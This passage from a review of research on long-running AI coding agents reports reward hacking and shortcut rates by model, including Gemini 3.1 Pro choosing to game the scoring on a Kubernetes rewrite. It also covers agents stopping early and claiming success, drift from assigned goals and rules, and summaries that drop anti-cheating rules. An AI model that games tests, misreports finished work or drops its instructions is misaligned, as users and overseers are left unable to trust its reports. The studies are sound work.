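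The initial translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it compiled at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. The test suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux alone. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version.

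The tests still missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and Bun has fixed all of them. One came from a slip that a better overall plan would not have prevented. An agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used a much larger number, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.

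Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude Code, so an outside user's experience is more convincing. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tested the rewrite, found that it behaved better than the stable release, and put it into production. Prisma also warned that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts where Rust's safety checks do not apply.

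Bun later released the Rust version as Bun 1.4 and reported that Claude Code's typical processor use had fallen from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent. But that release also changed how Bun manages memory, so the rewrite may account for only part of the drop.

The project is strong evidence that agents can reliably do an enormous amount of work when they have good tests and close supervision. It is much weaker evidence that they can design software, because Sumner deliberately kept the original architecture. The main exception was the division of the program into about 100 packages. Sumner's preparation left circular dependencies between them, and the agents worked out where the code should go.

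### What published successes leave out

Readers of these accounts do not know how many similar projects failed. Suppose 50 teams each try a project with a one-in-ten chance of success, and only the successful teams publish. Readers would see about five successes, the same as if only five teams had tried and all had succeeded.

Cursor's old system, for example, had struggled with SQLite, but Lin described this only once the new system had succeeded. He also mentions in a footnote that Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out because the model's runs got out of control and there was no time to adjust the prompts. Lin deserves credit for disclosing both failures, but many companies would have no reason to do so.

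The accounts also lack a comparison group. Nobody gave a human team, or one agent with the same budget, the same task as Cursor's browser agents. The closest comparison is the small browser described earlier, which embedding-shapes built with a single Codex agent in response to Cursor's announcement. According to Willison, it used no outside Rust packages, though it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. It shows that a basic browser doesn't require a huge group of agents, but not that one agent is better than thousands, because embedding-shapes, a skilled programmer, attempted less than Cursor did and guided the agent throughout. Willison wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that such groups were worthwhile.

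The amount of code and activity a system produces can't replace a comparison with another system, because the worse system may produce more of both, as the old one did in the SQLite experiment. With Fable 5 as planner, the old and new systems both reached a perfect score, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. In the Grok runs, the old system also made far more commits than the new one, mostly because its agents kept undoing and redoing one another's work.

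Every company here also had something to gain from a good result. Cursor sells coding agents and makes Composer 2.5, the cheap worker model that did well in its SQLite test. OpenAI supplied the model for the browser, and Bun belongs to the company whose model rewrote it. Public code and outside users make the basic facts easier to check, but they don't show how many earlier attempts there were.

### Do planner roles make up for missing ability or a crowded context?

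Cursor found that it needed separate planners. Lin's explanation is that an agent working alone has to keep both the overall goal and the details of its current code in its context. Separating the roles gives planners room for the goal and workers room for the details. Lin suspects that this matters more than the number of agents working at once. The need for separate planners could also mean that a single agent cannot plan a large project.

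The SQLite runs give this explanation some support. In two of the four combinations, the planners and workers ran the same model, so that model could evidently plan well enough when planning was its only job. But a small context window cannot be the whole problem, because the combined planner and executor in the earlier system summarised its context whenever it reached the limit and still neglected its planning. Performance may suffer from a long, crowded context well before the window is full, as it did in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

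Other evidence points to a weakness in planning. When the agents had equal status, each could have taken on one hard part of the browser, but they chose easy tasks until Cursor made some of them responsible for the whole project. Planners also produced conflicting designs until their instructions required them to prevent this. But these planners did not know about each other's work, so missing information may have contributed as much as poor judgement.

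Large projects need planners partly because they have so many agents. By the time Cursor turned to large groups, a single agent using newer models had built a simple browser without JavaScript, and Lin's main complaint was that one agent would take too long to build a complete one. Hundreds of human programmers would also need someone to divide the work. Bun's agents managed without planner agents because the existing files, compiler errors and failing tests provided ready-made tasks, and Sumner decided the order.

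The results from the mixed teams are also inconclusive. Cheap workers under a strong planner did about as well as GPT-5.5 did in both roles, which suggests that good planning can make up for weaker coding. But Cursor did not try a cheap planner with strong workers, so the strong planner may not have been necessary. It also did not test a single agent that planned, cleared its context and then carried out the plan one task at a time. That test would have separated the benefit of a fresh context from the benefit of a dedicated planner.

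## Drift from the goal, early stopping and shortcuts

Lin blamed the lapses of Cursor's combined planner and executor on its many jobs, but agents with a single job can also depart from their goal. People often call any such departure drift, although the word covers at least four different failures:

| Failure | What the agent does | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Loses a requirement it once took into account | Early notes mention the requirement, later ones don't, and later code breaks it |
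| Substitution | Replaces the goal with an easier one | The agent runs into difficulty, then describes the task in narrower terms, such as a "simplified version" |
| Early stopping | Declares the work finished when it is not | A final message claims success with time left and no check of the missing parts |
| Shortcut | Satisfies the test without doing the task | The agent works on the scoring instead of the software |

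These failures seem to have different causes. Forgetting suggests that the model's context is too limited. Substitution and shortcuts suggest that training has made the model more likely to produce work that only looks successful than to report that it failed. Early stopping suggests that the agent evaluates its own work poorly.

A log doesn't always show whether an agent drifted from the goal, stopped early or took a shortcut. If an agent submits a program without error handling, it may have forgotten the requirement, believed that it had met it or decided to skip it. The log can look the same in all three cases if the model does not show its reasoning. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift emerges gradually from actions that each seem plausible on their own, so a check at the end may reveal it only after the agent has wasted much of its effort.

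### Why agents fail at very long tasks

The largest published breakdown of such failures comes from *SWE-Marathon*, the benchmark with the C compiler task described earlier. Its 20 tasks include rebuilding software libraries, copying products such as Slack, training small models and making code run faster. Experts estimated that each task would take a person 40 to 400 hours, while agents had two to ten hours.

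The team tested 13 configurations with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 attempts in all. Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens, but a few very large ones raised that figure, and the median was 7.6 million. The model wrote only about 0.5 per cent of the tokens. Most of the rest came from the harness resending the growing prompt with every call.

In June 2026, every configuration solved fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the result is a poor guide to what the newest agents can do.

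To find out why agents failed, the team had GPT-5.5 read the logs of 746 failed attempts at ten of the tasks. It excluded 220 attempts in which the test system had crashed or the evidence was too thin. The other 526 each received one main cause:

| Main cause | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Implementation failure | The submitted work is wrong or incomplete; for example, it does not build or uses the wrong algorithm | 41.6% |
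| Timeout | The agent used all its time without a clean submission | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | The agent tried to satisfy the scoring instead of doing the task | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent chose to end the attempt before completing the task | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | The agent tested its work, but its tests were too weak or differed from the official ones | 4.0% |

The last two causes add up to only 11.6 per cent, although the paper's abstract lists both among the frequent reasons for failure. This is partly because the paper treated reward hacking as the main cause whenever an attempt showed any sign of cheating, whatever else had gone wrong.

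The team also used GPT-5.5 to identify contributing causes, and it found weak checking in 524 of the 526 failures. This figure explains little, because an agent that submits faulty work has almost always failed to run a test that would have exposed the fault. The team analysed only failed attempts, so the figure does not show whether successful agents checked their work any better.

The table has no row for "context loss or requirement drift". This was one of 14 detailed causes that GPT-5.5 could choose, but the published figures combine the 14 into the five broad causes.

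Long sessions also often go badly, though the cause is unclear. In Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, none of the 71 scored attempts that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9 per cent of those that did not. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have passed. Compaction may have removed something the agents needed, but agents are also more likely to reach compaction when the task is hard or they are already stuck.

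It is also unclear whether repetition causes failure. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9 per cent among attempts that repeated identical commands the least and 3.2 per cent among those that repeated them the most. One agent in Terminus 2 made the same call 877 times in a row. An agent may fail because it has lost track of what it has already tried, or it may already be stuck and repeat itself because it has run out of ideas.

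### Stopping early and misjudging the work

Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 show that an agent can submit unfinished work without mistakenly believing it is complete. In the first, the agent was writing the C compiler. Near the end of its time, it saw that 778 of the 780 visible tests passed and submitted the program as final. *SWE-Marathon* counts this as premature termination, but the agent knew about the two failures and accepted less than the task required, which is closer to substitution. The benchmark does not tell agents their time limit, so the agent could not know whether it had minutes or hours left to fix the failures.

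In the second, the agent was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Its own tests recorded 34,212 passes and no failures, so it submitted the work with full confidence. But it had misjudged the work, because its tests were less strict than the official ones and had silently accepted cases that the official ones included.

A harness can counter some early stopping by making the agent continue, as Carlini's script did by restarting each session. This might also have produced submissions in some of the 19 Zero2Repo runs that ended without one. It would have helped the WebAssembly agent less, because that agent had no failing test to work on and would have needed to find the gap in its own checks.

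*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents leave out when they build whole products. Eight models made three attempts at each of the Mercor study's 12 business applications. Every specification combined ordinary features, such as accounts and lists of records, with one hard requirement central to the product. In August 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 74 per cent of the checks on average.

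The ordinary features worked much more often than the central ones. The scheduling applications passed 84 per cent of the tests of basic features but 33 per cent of those for scheduling. The online shop passed 72 per cent of the tests of basic features but 8 per cent of those for simultaneous purchases. In 22 of 24 attempts, the shop sold its last item to two customers at once. Chauhan and colleagues compared the group of tests that the models handled best with the central requirement they handled worst, so some of the gap was inevitable.

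A product with a working login page and a broken booking system may be the result of substitution, but the study can't confirm this because it measured the products and not the agents' intentions. An agent that tried hard to prevent double bookings and failed would leave much the same program. Preventing them requires the agent to consider two requests arriving together, and a test with one user at a time will never reveal a failure to do so.

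### How often agents take shortcuts

The 15.4 per cent in the failure table covers only ten tasks. For all 1,300 attempts, the *SWE-Marathon* team had a language model help to review each log and rate how suspicious it was, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had taken some step towards a shortcut, and 0.85 meant that the submitted work contained one. By this measure, agents tried a shortcut in 13.8 per cent of attempts and submitted one in 10.2 per cent:

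| Model | Attempts | Tried a shortcut | Submitted one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 55 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

All 132 submitted shortcuts scored zero, because the benchmark checks for shortcuts separately and gives no credit for the tests they pass. The known shortcuts therefore did not inflate the scores. They may have lowered them, since an agent that takes a shortcut gives up its chance of an honest solution. The review could miss shortcuts that left no trace in the log, so the true rate may be higher. Desai, first author of *SWE-Marathon*, reports shortcut-seeking in 3 of 100 attempts by a newer model, GLM 5.2, and no submitted shortcuts.

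Training is a more likely explanation than ability for the differences in the table. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are both strong models, yet one submitted shortcuts in 26 per cent of its attempts and the other in 1 per cent. The harness may matter too, because reward hacking made up 24 per cent of GPT-5.5's analysed failures in Codex and 57 per cent in Terminus 2.

An agent can fully understand the goal and still take a shortcut. In one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, for which the reference solution has about 216,000 lines. After about 25 steps, it concluded that it could not do the task honestly and began looking for another way to pass. It may have been right that it could not finish in time, but it could still have built as much as possible and reported what was missing. That would also have scored zero under all-or-nothing scoring, but it would have been far more useful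 to a real customer.

### Experiments that push an agent away from its goal

Long software projects can fail for so many reasons that researchers cannot isolate drift from the logs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, therefore studied drift in a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. During 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but never a direct order to switch goals.

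Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its goal with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the share fell from 90 to 50 per cent, for example, drift would be 0.4. A negative result counted as zero. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only one almost eliminated the drift.

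That instruction helped less in a second experiment, where the agent followed a temporary goal and then had to return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

The agents seem to have been imitating their own past behaviour, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, rather than simply forgetting their instructions as more text accumulated. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the earlier conversation with nonsense replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

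Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter experiment with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift in the newer ones. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

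In a harder version with a temporary goal, most models recognised the correct goal after taking over and bought the right new shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A coding agent that takes over a half-finished program could similarly follow the specification in its new code but leave earlier departures from it in place. That would be consistent with the inherited errors Pan and colleagues found when agents extended their own programs.

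### Drift in coding agents

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) moved these experiments into OpenCode, a real harness. An agent received 12 programming requests in random order and a rule that applied to all of them. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a notice about a legal investigation. The researchers ran each version ten times with each of three models.

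One rule required agents to save time by reusing a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini mostly followed the rule. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more easily towards values they already hold, such as security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because it drifted away from privacy.

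A second model read the logs to find violations the agent had explicitly planned. For GPT-5 mini and the login rule, planned violations rose from none to 100 per cent by the ninth request, so the agent had not forgotten the rule. In another test, a rule required agents to put passwords directly into the code for convenience. Violations increased even without comments against this rule, but the second model found no sign that the agents had planned to break it. Those agents may have forgotten the rule or failed to apply it.

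A human programmer might also hesitate to follow an instruction after reading a notice from the legal department, and would probably ask someone. The experiments used small codebases and rules that forced a choice between two options. They show that coding agents can depart from an instruction within a dozen requests, but a typical large project doesn't contain comments with arguments against the specification.

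### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A requirement can also be lost when no agent has drifted from the goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

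The program could not meet both the safety and cost requirements. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program had to catch at least 27 of those. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even treating only those 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard.

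The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent running the same model. This gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so stronger models did not close it. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's safety score was only 3 points lower in a team.

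In logs of the Mythos Preview sepsis runs, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, found fewer of its harmful results and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours explained the recommender results less well.

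They also tried several remedies. On the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the team's score by 26 points. A safety document the manager wrote before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. This combination was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender. A group chat and several kinds of review, including safety reviews, did not reliably help.

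The study used only Claude models and measured how teams balanced two conflicting goals, so it does not show how often teams deliver incomplete software. But Cursor's workers also knew nothing about the larger system, and an agent that works only on its own part is usually following its instructions. Someone still has to run the finished program and compare it with the original request. Cursor made its root planner responsible for the whole request, which is closer to the remedy that worked than to a group chat.

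### Which of these failures better planning would prevent

An agent that forgets a requirement has in a sense failed to plan top-down, but rereading the specification may be enough to fix this, and an agent can do that without being any better at designing software. The responsibility gap in teams better supports the planning explanation, because the manager created it by dividing the work without making anyone responsible for the whole result.

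Neither explanation fits shortcuts well. An agent that deliberately games the scoring has not lost track of the goal or made a careless error, so a better architecture or a longer memory would not necessarily change what it tries to achieve. Better planning could still help indirectly if it made the task look feasible without cheating.

Design mistakes are more likely to be among the implementation failures, the largest group in *SWE-Marathon*. *SWE-Marathon* reports that on three tasks, agents often committed to a wrong structural choice and had no time to recover. This directly supports the planning explanation, but the paper doesn't count such cases. Two of the tasks involved speeding up a single specialised piece of code, and the third was a port of a blog program with about 4,000 lines, so none of them required an architecture for a large system.

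## Experiments that change the plan, the context, the budget or the training

Logs rarely show whether a failed agent lacked a good plan or carried one out badly. Experiments that keep the task the same and change one condition provide better evidence, although changing one condition often changes others too. For example, a planning method may add tests as well as a plan, and a team of agents usually does more work than a single agent.

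### Planning from features to functions

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, tested whether agents build larger systems when they plan with a graph instead of ordinary prose. Their Repository Planning Graph records what the software should do, which file will contain each feature and what data passes between the parts. Their system, ZeroRepo, completes the graph before it writes any code. For a machine-learning library, it works as follows:

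1. ZeroRepo searches a catalogue of 1.5 million software features for ones that match the request. It also explores less obvious branches of the catalogue, and a language model decides which features to keep.
2. The model groups the features into modules. For example, it moves a measure of clustering quality out of the clustering algorithms and into a module for evaluation.
3. Each module gets a folder, and each group of related features gets a file, such as `linear_models.py`.
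4. The model decides what data the modules exchange, defines shared structures such as a common base class for the algorithms, and turns each feature into a function or part of a class.
5. ZeroRepo writes the functions in order of dependency, so each one relies only on code that already exists. It writes tests for a function first and then has up to eight rounds to make the code pass them. Only functions that pass enter the repository.

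Luo and colleagues tested ZeroRepo by having it rebuild six well-known Python projects, including scikit-learn and Django, from general descriptions with the names changed. Each system chose its own functions and interfaces, so a language model had to find the function that matched each test and adapt the test to it. A category of features counted as covered if the new program had at least one feature from that category.

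| System | Model | Feature categories covered | Tests passed | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 23,977 |
| Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.2% | 33.9% | 10,587 |
| OpenHands, an open-source harness | o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% | 292 |
| Original projects | Human developers | – | 81.0% | 97,820 |

The same model did very badly in OpenHands, so a better model does not explain ZeroRepo's lead. But ZeroRepo differed from the other systems in more than its graph. It also had the catalogue, tested every function separately, and could run many more rounds of debugging.

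The researchers tested ZeroRepo without its catalogue and without graph-guided search. Without the catalogue, its plan for the scikit-learn task covered 87.2 per cent of the categories after 30 rounds instead of 95.7, but reached 97.9 per cent after 40, so the catalogue mostly saved time. Without the graph to guide its searches, the agent needed 13.3 steps instead of 6.2 to find the relevant code during integration testing, and 8.5 instead of 5.8 during debugging.

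Luo and colleagues conclude that the graph's structure is responsible for the results. Neither test fully supports this, because neither removes the graph from planning while keeping the function-by-function testing. They try to isolate the graph's effect by comparing ZeroRepo with Claude Code, but Claude Code also ran a different model and tested its code differently.

A plan made entirely in advance also can't use what the agent learns about the problem while writing the code. *Repo0* (2026) criticises the Repository Planning Graph for serving as a fixed blueprint and instead lets the architecture change throughout the work.

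### The same plan as text and as automatic checks

*CodeSpec*, from July 2026, comes closer to separating the plan from the checking. The model splits a requested feature into smaller requirements. For each one, it traces a chain of functions and classes from the user's call to the result the user sees, and it must justify every link using the requirement and the existing code.

The model then turns each chain into two sets of automated checks. Architecture checks confirm that each part exists and connects to the next one, and that the right data passes between them. Behaviour checks run the code and examine its outputs, how it handles unusual inputs and how its state changes. The agent sees which checks fail and keeps working until they all pass or its budget runs out.

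On the 200 FeatureBench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an average of 43.4 per cent of the tests with mini-SWE-agent and 49.9 per cent with CodeSpec. It passed 46.1 per cent with RTADev, an older method that plans the architecture in prose. The number of fully solved tasks rose much less, from 25 with mini-SWE-agent to 28 with CodeSpec. On a 100-task version of the benchmark, mini-SWE-agent solved 24 tasks and CodeSpec solved 17.

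The team also removed parts of the method on a set of 30 tasks:

| Checks available to the agent | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62.6% | 7 |
| Architecture only | 64.0% | 6 |
| Behaviour only | 66.6% | 7 |
| Both | 70.7% | 9 |

The first row is identical to the result for plain mini-SWE-agent, so those agents probably had no plan either. Each percentage has a standard error of five or six points, which makes the ranking of the two kinds of check very uncertain.

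In a further experiment, agents received the same kind of plan as text, without the checks. They did about as well as agents with checks on tasks with short instructions. When the instructions were 3,000 to 5,000 words long, agents with checks passed 71.8 per cent of the tests and agents with only the text plan passed 43.8 per cent. In one task, agents with text plans identified the main parts of the feature but omitted an import and left a conversion step incomplete.

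This favours the reliability explanation, because agents that had a plan still failed to carry it out. But splitting 30 tasks into several groups leaves only a few in each, so one or two tasks could account for much of the gap.

CodeSpec's results on NL2Repo-Bench also fit poorly with the idea that planning is what limits agents on large projects. When both used the same model, CodeSpec beat Claude Code by 8.0 percentage points on the smallest libraries but by only 1.1 on the largest. If planning were the limit, a planning method like CodeSpec should help most on the largest libraries, unless the model's plans also get worse as projects grow.

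On Lolbench, giving agents a file tree and interfaces taken from a finished solution more than doubled the number of tasks each agent solved, without any extra checks. By contrast, a plan the model wrote for itself seems to have needed checks to be of much use. The exact names and file locations in the supplied plan explain some of the difference, but the agents' own plans may also be worse.

### Replacing new code with tested components

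*Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that gives agents a library of 1,424 code components, most of them taken from existing projects. The median component has 214 lines in two files and comes with nine tests. When a project needs a component, a language model rewrites it to fit and runs its tests again.

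The benchmark has 522 Python packages that agents must rebuild from their public interfaces. A score of 0 means that a program does no better on the package's tests than an empty one, and 1 means that it matches the original. GPT-5.6-terra improved as the researchers added parts of the system:

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---:|
| One attempt | 0.217 |
| Up to five attempts per module, with test results | 0.318 |
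| The same, plus a diagnosis of each failure | 0.347 |
| The same, plus similar source files to edit | 0.353 |
| Components to edit instead of files | 0.409 |
| Components that a model adapts and tests separately | 0.513 |

The large gain came from working code that already fitted the new project. When agents could read a component, its interface and its tests but had to write their own code, they scored 0.354, barely more than without the library. They did slightly worse still when they had to use the component unchanged.

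The gain therefore comes partly from each component's tested internal design and partly from leaving the agent less code to write and fewer chances to make mistakes. The separate tests also contribute by catching some errors before they reach the rest of the program. Jin and colleagues did not provide an overall architecture, so their result is weak evidence about whether agents can divide a system into parts themselves.

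Some of the components came from the same projects that the agents had to rebuild. Without those components, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.474. On the largest packages, which average 119 modules, it fell from 0.338 to 0.221, still above the 0.129 that agents reached with test results alone. Each package's own tests were both the specification and the basis for the score, so the benchmark is less demanding than one with hidden tests.

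### Context windows and compaction

Comparisons between models with different context windows are hard to interpret because the models differ in many other ways. In 2025, *NL2Repo-Bench* reported that Claude models with million-token windows did better than models with smaller ones, and concluded that a large window was necessary but not sufficient. Later results contradict the claim that it is necessary. The small open model in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, which had a window of about 262,000 tokens, scored higher than any of those Claude models. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* also reports that some models with 128,000-token windows beat models with million-token windows, but it gives no scores.

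Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how early each model compacted its context. They ran the agents in OpenCode with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. On average, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and at most twice at the highest.

On two ProgramBench tasks, changing the token threshold made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, scores for the first two models also held steady. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the three, scored about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more but 0.38 at the lowest threshold. This fits the argument in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) that the value of managing context depends on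 the model's strength as well as the size of its context window.

Salle and colleagues also had the harness save the full history to a file before each compaction, so the agent could look up anything the summary left out. This did not raise the scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell further, from 0.38 to about 0.24. With only two runs per task, the study could have missed small effects. But if lost details were the main cause of failure, the file should have helped, provided the agents read it.

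Agents may need the history less because their own code preserves much of their progress. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured this on 96 tasks from SWE-bench that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in three attempts out of three. They interrupted a successful attempt and had another model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. Opus 4.8 then continued with as many actions as the original attempt had left. In further runs, it had no summary, or neither a summary nor the changes it had already made to the code:

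| Point of interruption | Summary and changed code | Changed code only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% of the way through | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

At the last interruption, the changed code raised the success rate by 56 percentage points and the summary added another 14. The summary could account for more of the gain in a big project, where the reasons for a design matter for longer. The original attempts averaged only 8,800 tokens, far too few to need compaction in practice, and a summary a tenth as long leaves out much of the detail. Some of the failures may also be ordinary variation, since a model that solves a task three times can still fail on the fourth.

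Well-timed compaction can also help. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes an agent trained to compact its context at natural breaks, such as between finding the cause of a bug and starting the repair. The agent solved fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its requests to compact.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

An agent can recover many facts about a program by reading the code, but the code may not record instructions about how to work. The ProgramBench prompt has three rules against cheating, which forbid agents to copy the original program, use the internet or derive their version from the original. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a missing rule rarely came back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

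The omissions show how an agent could lose a requirement without any effect on its test score. They do not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

The researchers found the same pattern in 44 sessions between real users and coding agents. Summaries omitted 6.2 per cent of the users' requirements for features, but 35.9 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of their instructions about what to leave alone. An architectural rule, such as a ban on using the storage format outside one module, resembles the instructions that summaries omitted most often. The study did not test whether agents forget such rules or whether this harms their designs.

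### Information far back in the context

None of these compaction experiments shows what happens when a fact the agent needs is still in its context but far back. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the context grew, but their task was simple addition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a suitable test for coding, in which researchers would start with a repository task and the minimum material needed to solve it, add controlled amounts of other text, and run each version several times. Any fall in the score would then come from the longer context rather than a harder task.

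Even an agent that used its whole context window perfectly would have to search a very large system. According to *Stratum* (2026), Django's code alone comes to 6.2 million tokens, about six times the largest window in commercial use. In a sample of 852 commits from four projects, 76.5 per cent of the file pairs that developers changed together had no direct import between them. An agent that only follows imports would therefore miss many of the connections it needs, whatever the size of its window.

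### More attempts and more time

Extra time helped on ProgramBench, where Claude Opus 5 kept improving its programs over five episodes. MirrorCode's far larger budgets may account for some of its higher scores. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, extra attempts soon helped less. Going from one attempt to five raised the score from 0.217 to 0.318, but going to eight raised it only to 0.344. Eight attempts cost almost as much as the full component system, which scored 0.513, so extra attempts alone don't explain the system's higher score.

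Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, found even less benefit from a larger budget. They raised the limit for a single agent from 100 steps to 200 on PaperBench and on Commit0-Lite, where agents complete Python libraries from a skeleton and a set of tests. Their three models' scores changed little, and some fell. The researchers concluded that longer runs do not remove the main bottleneck.

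That conclusion goes too far, because most agents probably did not need the higher step limit. With a limit of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after an average of 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0-Lite. The experiment shows that letting agents continue is not enough, but it doesn't show what they could have done if the harness had made them continue.

### A team of agents against a single agent

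Geng and Neubig then compared the single agent with a team of agents running the same model, made up of a manager and several engineers. The manager works out which parts of the project depend on others and assigns the parts that are ready. Each engineer works in a separate copy of the repository, tests the code and submits it, and the manager merges it into the main version. If the changes conflict, the engineer who submitted them must fix them.

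| Model | PaperBench: one agent | Manager and 2 engineers | Commit0-Lite: one agent | Manager and 4 engineers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 46.5 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 57.0 |

The paper's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points both come from MiniMax 2.5. Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each benchmark.

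The teams also did much more work. On Commit0-Lite, the Sonnet 4.5 team took 313 steps, compared with 85 for the single agent, and cost about four times as much. It also took more than twice as long, even though the engineers worked in parallel. The study did not include a single agent that did as much work as a team, so the gain could come from the division of labour, the engineers' fresh contexts or the extra work.

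Separate copies of the repository seem to have mattered. When Sonnet 4.5 engineers shared one copy and were only told not to interfere with each other, their PaperBench score was 55.5, below that of a single agent. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

Two runs on the same library, minitorch, suggest that the manager's plan can greatly affect a team's score. In one, the manager assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, which many other parts depended on, and the team passed 34.3 per cent of the tests. In the other, the manager never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7 per cent. The single agent started the file but did not finish it, and passed 17.4 per cent. Such differences would be expected if the planning explanation is right, but two runs are weak evidence.

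Extra checking also helped. In a trial on eight libraries, teams passed 60.2 per cent of the tests when the manager reviewed the work in every round, compared with 55.1 per cent when the engineers checked only their own, but the reviews made the runs 64 per cent longer. Final scores may not show problems in how a team works, so *AsynCodeBench* (2026) traces whether agents pass on what the others need.

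### Training on whole repositories

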